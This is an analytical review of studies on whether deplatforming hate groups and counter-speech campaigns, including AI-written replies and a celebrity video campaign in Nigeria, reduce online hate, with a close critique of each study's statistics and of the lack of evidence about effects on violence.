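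Parler's users moved to other fringe sites, so the shutdown achieved little. The study's estimates for those other sites have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so it could probably have missed a fall of a few points in total use. It also measured only visits, which don't show whether the posts people read on the new sites were more or less hateful.

Activity fell after Reddit's bans but not in this case, perhaps because Parler's users had already left the mainstream. Someone who belongs to a hateful group on Reddit may also go there for football and recipes, and may spend more time on those after losing the group. Parler's users could move to rival sites, and political anger was high at the time. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) explains why that is difficult to arrange: taking down even one independent forum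 requires several internet companies to cooperate.

### A smaller audience and a more extreme remainder

A ban can reduce the total amount of hate and still make violence more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform bans a group with 100,000 members, each of whom writes 10 hateful posts a month. After the ban, 20,000 members move to a new site and write 25 hateful posts a month each, 50,000 stay on the old platform and write 2 each, and 30,000 stop posting hate. A post gets 500 views on the old platform and 100 on the new one.

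| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts a month by members who move | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Hateful posts a month by everyone else | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| Total hateful posts a month | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Views of hateful posts a month | 500 million | 100 million |
| Attacks a year by members who move | 4 | 8 |
| Attacks a year by everyone else | 6 | 4 |
| Total attacks a year | 10 | 12 |

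In this example, hateful posts fall by 40% and views by 80%, but attacks rise by 20%, from 10 to 12. Posts would rise only if the people who moved wrote more than 45 posts each, but attacks could rise well before that point because they depend on a few people. If the move made no one more violent, attacks would fall from 10 to 8. The outcome depends on how the most committed members react, and the studies of posts and visits provide little evidence about that.

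A new site can be more extreme than the old one even if the ban radicalized no one. If the 20,000 people who moved had always written 25 hateful posts a month, the average on the new site would be high because the milder members had stayed behind. This kind of selection is likely, since *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers* cites research in which users who behaved antisocially were more likely to move. To separate selection from radicalization, researchers have to compare what the same people wrote before and after the ban.

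### Banning a forum or quarantining it

Reddit can also quarantine a forum, which keeps it out of feeds, searches and recommendations and shows visitors a warning before they enter. Because members keep their meeting place, they have less reason to move elsewhere, but also less reason to leave the movement. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) compared bans and quarantines by looking at r/exredpill, a forum that helps people leave anti-feminist movements.

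Reddit banned r/Braincels, a forum for incels, in October 2019, and r/MGTOW, whose members advocate avoiding women, in August 2021. Russo and colleagues compared activity in r/exredpill over the 120 days before and after each ban, using 48 other forums to estimate what that activity would have been without the ban.

| Change in r/exredpill | After the r/Braincels ban | After the r/MGTOW ban |
|---|---|---|
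| Posts and comments | +88% | +65% |
| New members | +174% | +32% |
| New members who came from the banned forum | +95% (46 people) | +23% (21 people) |

The newcomers don't seem to have joined to cause trouble. Two of the researchers read 200 comments by new members and found that 94% neither attacked the forum nor supported the old movements.

The effect was smaller than the percentages suggest. The data include 50,379 users of r/Braincels and 122,526 of r/MGTOW, so the bans led about one in 1,100 r/Braincels users and one in 5,800 r/MGTOW users to the recovery forum. Others may have left the movement without posting there. Even a few dozen departures could matter if they included someone who would have become violent, but the study can't show whether they did.

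Quarantines had no clear effect. One appeared to raise the number of people arriving from fringe forums by 25%, but Russo and colleagues dismissed this as a likely fluke because they had tested six results and the p-value was 0.045. Arrivals increased after both bans, and those increases passed the stricter test they used.

Quarantines may still help recovery. After the r/MGTOW quarantine, activity in r/exredpill rose by an estimated 39%, which wasn't statistically significant but could be real. Reddit had quarantined both forums more than a year before it banned them, so the study measures what a ban adds after a quarantine. A ban without a prior quarantine might have a different effect.

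### Pressure from an app store

Other companies can also force a platform to moderate. On 27 July 2022, Google tightened its rules for apps in its Play Store, including its rules on violent threats. McRae studied the effect on Gettr, which was already in the store, and on Truth Social, Trump's network, which was trying to get in. Google rejected Truth Social in August over posts that incited violence, then approved it in October. McRae compared the two with Gab, which Google had expelled in 2017 and which had nothing to gain from complying.

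McRae collected more than 28 million posts by 62,000 users and scored them with Perspective's measure of threats. On Gettr and Truth Social, threats fell most among the users who had previously made the most threats. For each standard deviation more threatening a user had been before the change, their threats fell by a further 40% to 60% of the earlier average, compared with Gab. This figure compares users with one another and doesn't measure the total fall in threats. The difference appeared immediately and lasted until the end of 2024.

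Regression to the mean could explain part of the effect, as with the most toxic Twitter users in the German study. Truth Social had existed for only five months, so its users' earlier scores are probably less reliable than those of Gab users and would drop more by chance. The similar result on Gettr, which was a year old, makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

Unlike Parler's removal, Google's rule change didn't drive threats elsewhere, as far as McRae could tell. People who used both Gettr and Gab did not post significantly more threats on Gab. The change got no press coverage that McRae could find, and both networks stayed online, so users had no dramatic event to react to. They could still have moved their threats to private chats, which the study didn't cover.

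Besides affecting threats, the policy led users who had often posted about election fraud, vaccines or the Capitol attack to do so less, although most of those posts were legal. An app store can extend moderation to platforms that would otherwise be safe havens, but doing so gives the company that runs it a lot of influence over political debate.

### No measure of violence

None of these studies measured attacks. Thomas and Wahedi write that reducing hate online can affect behaviour offline, but they base this on other research, including Müller and Schwarz's work on Germany. Facebook banned Myanmar's generals after nearly all the refugees had fled, so those bans can't show whether banning reduces attacks either.

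Attacks are too rare for most of these study designs to detect a change in them. The six Facebook audiences had about 264,000 members in total. At Germany's rate of anti-refugee incidents, a population of that size would account for one or two incidents in two months. Even if the followers of hate organizations were ten times as violent, there would be about 13 incidents, far too few to detect a 20% fall.

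Comparing towns, as the study of the German law did, would be more promising if Meta worked out how many followers of a banned organization lived in each town. Removals at different times would help researchers separate the effect of a ban from that of an election or a riot. They should follow the towns for at least a year, because the closest followers became more hateful before they became less so.

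## Answering hate instead of removing it: counter-speech trials

A ban can push people toward a less moderated site, but a critical reply gives them little reason to leave. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) lists this as an advantage of counter-speech, along with avoiding accusations of censorship. Organizations can reply directly to hateful posts or send messages in advance to people who are likely to post hate, for example through advertisements.

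A direct reply can correct a false claim, condemn the post, warn its author or make a joke. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) describes an early classification of Twitter replies into eight such types. Other users can read the reply, so it may influence them even if the post's author ignores it. But somebody has to find the post first, and many people may have read it by then. A message sent in advance avoids that delay, but it can't correct a particular rumour.

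*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the research, reports that people who had posted hate posted less of it after counter-speech in some studies and more in others. The results depended partly on who replied, what they wrote and what the researchers measured.

### Who sends the reply

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) reports an experiment, run in August and September 2015, on 242 Twitter users who had aimed a racist slur at someone. The sample was meant to contain only white men, although about two-thirds gave neither a name nor a photo. Munger replied to some of the users from invented accounts, reminding them that such language hurts real people. Each account had a cartoon of a white or a Black man as its profile picture, and either more than 500 followers or at most ten. A control group got no reply.

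Only replies from a white man with many followers had a significant effect. In the following week, the 50 people who got one used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the difference shrank to 0.11, and after two months it was no longer significant. Among the 84 less anonymous people, use of the slur rose after replies from a Black man with few followers, but with about 17 people in each group, that increase could easily be due to chance.

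Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, also found that the messenger matters. They replied to sectarian hate on Arab Twitter and ran a survey experiment in Lebanon. Their messages appealed to a shared national or religious identity, with or without an endorsement from elites. Endorsed appeals to a shared religion reduced hostile language most consistently, so a stranger's reply may be a poor test of what a respected cleric could achieve.

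### What the reply says

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues varied the message but kept the sender the same. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets. Some got a reply about how much such language hurts the people it targets. Some were warned that friends and family could see the tweet, and others got a picture of an animal with a caption telling them to stop tweeting. The rest got no reply.

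People assigned to receive the empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet, and they sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* calls the results clear and puts the reduction in hateful tweets at about a third.

That reduction is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.056, or 0.112 after a correction for testing several outcomes. People in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly. The researchers had preregistered the share as an outcome, but not the number. The reply may have made people tweet less without making their tweets less hateful.

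A larger trial a year later found a similar but smaller effect on deletion. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, studied 2,102 users and tested three replies meant to get them to see the target's point of view. One asked the user to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the targeted group. Another asked them to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter. The third described how such tweets hurt a friend or colleague of the person replying.

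Taken together, these replies raised the share of tweet authors who deleted their tweet from 5.1% to 8.7%, or one extra deletion for every 28 people who got a reply. A simple message of disapproval had no significant effect. None of the replies significantly changed how much xenophobia people posted over the next four weeks. Tweet authors wrote 418 responses; 13 were apologetic, and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

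The effect on other readers may matter more. Xenophobic tweets averaged 0.9 likes when answered with one of the three perspective messages, compared with 2.0 in the control group. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the extra deletions would explain only about 0.08 likes of the difference unless users mostly deleted their popular tweets. If online hate adds to violence by making hatred seem acceptable, fewer likes could help even when the author isn't persuaded. But the difference in likes was also no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08).

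Ordinary users may not need a special technique to counter hate. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they contained no facts. The study did not assign replies at random, so people may have offered plain opinions mainly in discussions that were already calmer.

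Counter-speech may achieve less inside communities built around hate. ISI (2024), a research institute at the University of Southern California, reported the "surprising ineffectiveness" of counter-speech on Reddit. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that arguments between supporters of opposing parties have had no effect or a polarizing one. A reply might therefore discourage someone from posting hate without changing what they believe.

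### Replies written by AI

Volunteers can't answer every hateful post, but a language model could write a reply to each one in seconds. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel tested such replies on 2,664 people who had posted hate on X (*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, 2024). Some people got a reply that a language model had written for their post, some got a stock message, and a control group got no reply. Both kinds of reply came in two versions, one appealing to empathy and one warning of consequences.

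The stock warning reduced hate, but the tailored replies did not and may have made it worse. The earlier trials suggested nearly the opposite, since warnings failed and empathy had some effect. Small differences in wording, the people sampled or the platform's rules may matter as much as the general strategy. An organization should therefore test its own messages before sending them to thousands of people.

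Newer work is more favourable to tailoring. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) generates replies with a model that uses a person's earlier Reddit comments to infer their interests and writing style. A more persuasive reply may still fail to change what its target posts next, so these results don't overturn the field experiment. Today's models are better than those of 2024, but only another trial on a live platform could show whether their replies work.

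The 2026 paper warns that the same technique could produce manipulative political messages at scale, and it recommends human review and telling people that an AI is involved. In a conflict, a government could use such a system to flood its critics with replies and call it counter-speech. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, which grew out of a February 2025 workshop, describes a more modest role, in which AI helps people decide whether to respond and what to write. This could make it easier for inexperienced users to reply, but it wouldn't protect them from retaliation.

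### A celebrity campaign in Nigeria

The largest trial of advance messages took place on X in Nigeria, where ethnic tensions are high. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) used a classifier trained on Nigerian posts to find people who had written, shared or liked at least two posts expressing ethnic hate. A check of 50 of these people confirmed this for about 80%. The final sample had 73,136 people.

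The researchers divided participants into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned or reposted each other. They assigned each cluster to get advertisements or not, then switched the assignment of 18% of individuals so that clusters would contain people from both groups. From 29 November 2023 to 17 April 2024, X could show the treatment group a 42-second video in which seven celebrities from different ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting ethnic hate because it contributes to violence.

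Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group compared with the control group. X showed the video to only 45.8% of the treatment group, an average of 52 times each. If the whole difference came from the people who got the video, dividing 2.5% by 0.458 gives the 5.5% reduction that Jahani and colleagues report for them.

The 2.5% better predicts what a similar campaign would achieve, because an advertiser can't make X show a video to everyone. The 5.5% is the video's effect on the people X chose to show it to, and others might have responded differently.

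### Less posting of every kind

The campaign also reduced the total number of posts by 4.6%. If hate posts fell by 2.5%, hate would make up a slightly larger share of what people wrote and shared.

However, the two percentages are not quite comparable. The researchers added 1 to each person's monthly count before taking the logarithm, to include people with no hate posts. For someone with one hate post a month, a 2.5% fall in "count plus 1" is 0.05 posts, or 5% of that person's hate posts. Adding 1 hardly affects the percentage for total posts, because the median participant had 133 a month. Hate posts may therefore have fallen by about the same percentage as other posts. Either way, there is no good evidence that hate fell as a share of posts.

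| Change during the campaign | Hate posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −2.5% | −4.6% |
| The half with the smaller share of hate before | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| The half with the larger share of hate before | −1.9% (not significant) | −2.8% (not significant) |

Fewer hate posts still means less hate for others to read. But if people used X less because they were tired of seeing the same advertisement, the celebrities' appeal may not have changed anyone's views. People might also have spent that time on WhatsApp or another platform the trial didn't cover.

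The campaign had no significant effect on the more hateful half of participants, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 2%, so they may have responded as much as the others. Because this half includes anyone whose posts were more than about 0.5% hateful, the result is also weak evidence about committed extremists.

In the two months before the campaign, the treatment group already had slightly fewer hate posts than the control group. Jahani and colleagues think this is because people who saw the video later deleted some of their older posts. That is plausible, because people in the reply trials also deleted tweets. If the groups had already begun to diverge for another reason, the campaign's effect would be smaller than it seems.

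### How long the effect lasted

About 75% of the effect persisted over the four months after the campaign, according to the researchers. This figure doesn't come from comparing the treatment and control groups in those months. It comes from a regression across all participants, which asks how closely each person's change in posting during the campaign predicts their change afterwards:

change afterwards = α + β × change during the campaign + adjustment for earlier posting + error

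The estimate of β is 0.75, but the regression doesn't include whether a person was assigned the video. Someone in the control group who started a demanding job in January might post less both during the campaign and afterwards, which would raise the estimate. The estimate could therefore be near 0.75 even if the video's effect disappeared the day the advertisements stopped.

Jahani and colleagues cite simulations in which this method recovers the true persistence. But the method works here only if changes caused by the video last as long as changes with other causes, and whether they do is in doubt. Comparing the two groups after the campaign would be less precise but wouldn't depend on that assumption.

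### The claimed spread to people who never got the video

The researchers also report that the campaign reduced hate among people outside the trial. They found no sign that the effect spread between participants, who rarely reposted each other. They then examined 400 accounts outside the trial that got at least 37% of their reposts from participants. By chance, some of these accounts had more treated participants in their audience than others.

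For each extra percentage point of the audience assigned to the video, participants shared 2.9% fewer of the account's hate posts. People outside the trial shared 2.1% fewer, although this estimate wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.075). The paper applies the effect to the accounts' actual audiences to estimate an average fall of about 53% in hate reposts.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the direct effect. Being assigned to the video reduced a person's own hate reposts by 2.6%. If one more person out of every 100 in an account's audience is assigned to it, the account should lose about 0.03% of its hate reposts, but the estimated loss is about 100 times as large. Even if that person stopped reposting altogether, the account would lose only about 1%.

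Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system accounts for the difference, because it showed an account's posts to fewer people once they drew fewer reposts, but they had no access to that system. They found no similar pattern before the campaign, so chance is a less likely explanation. But when they gave more weight to reposts of more hateful content in measuring each account's audience, the estimated reductions shrank to about 0.9% and 0.8% per percentage point, and neither was significant. The effect may spread to some extent, but an organization shouldn't expect a campaign like this to produce reductions as large as half.

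The paper's cost comparison has a similar weakness. The campaign cost about $7,500 a month, which the researchers calculate is 71% cheaper than moderation for each percentage point of hate reduced. But the campaign's 2.5% is a share of the treatment group's hate posts, while their figure for moderation is the share of all hate speech that Facebook was said to remove, so one percentage point doesn't represent the same number of posts in both cases.

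### What fewer hateful posts imply for violence

None of these trials measured violence. If attacks fell by 2.5%, as hate posts did in Nigeria, a trial with two equal arms would need about 25,000 attacks in its control arm to detect the change reliably. Even to detect a 5.5% fall, it would need about 5,000.

The number of posts may also be a poor guide to a campaign's effect on violence. A video of celebrities from several ethnic groups appearing together could make attacks seem less acceptable to people who never post hate, and this would not show up in a count of posts. But a video is unlikely to stop someone who is already organizing an attack.

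The Nigerian clusters grouped people by their interactions on X, not by where they lived, so measuring offline behaviour would require assigning whole towns to the campaign. Radio suits this better than advertisements on X because it also reaches people who aren't on the platform. However, broadcasts can spill over into neighbouring villages, as hate radio did in Rwanda.

Surveys are especially unreliable after such a campaign. Someone who has heard 52 times that ethnic hate is wrong knows which answer sounds good, whatever they think. Researchers could instead record behaviour that is more common than armed attacks, such as fighting at markets or continuing to share a well with people from other groups. The observers shouldn't know which towns had the campaign, or they might expect to see less conflict there.

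Schools also let researchers study behaviour within a whole community. Munger cites an experiment in 56 schools (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2016) as evidence that efforts against prejudice work better when they come from students whom others look up to. Students are likely to know such a messenger personally, unlike a celebrity in an advertisement.

Even for common incidents, a trial must be large to detect a change. Suppose communities average five fights a year, and the standard deviation of their underlying rates is half that average. Researchers would need about 150 communities in each arm to detect a 20% fall within a year. A government or a large aid agency could run a trial of that size. But a fall in fights at markets wouldn't prove that a militia had become less likely to attack a village.
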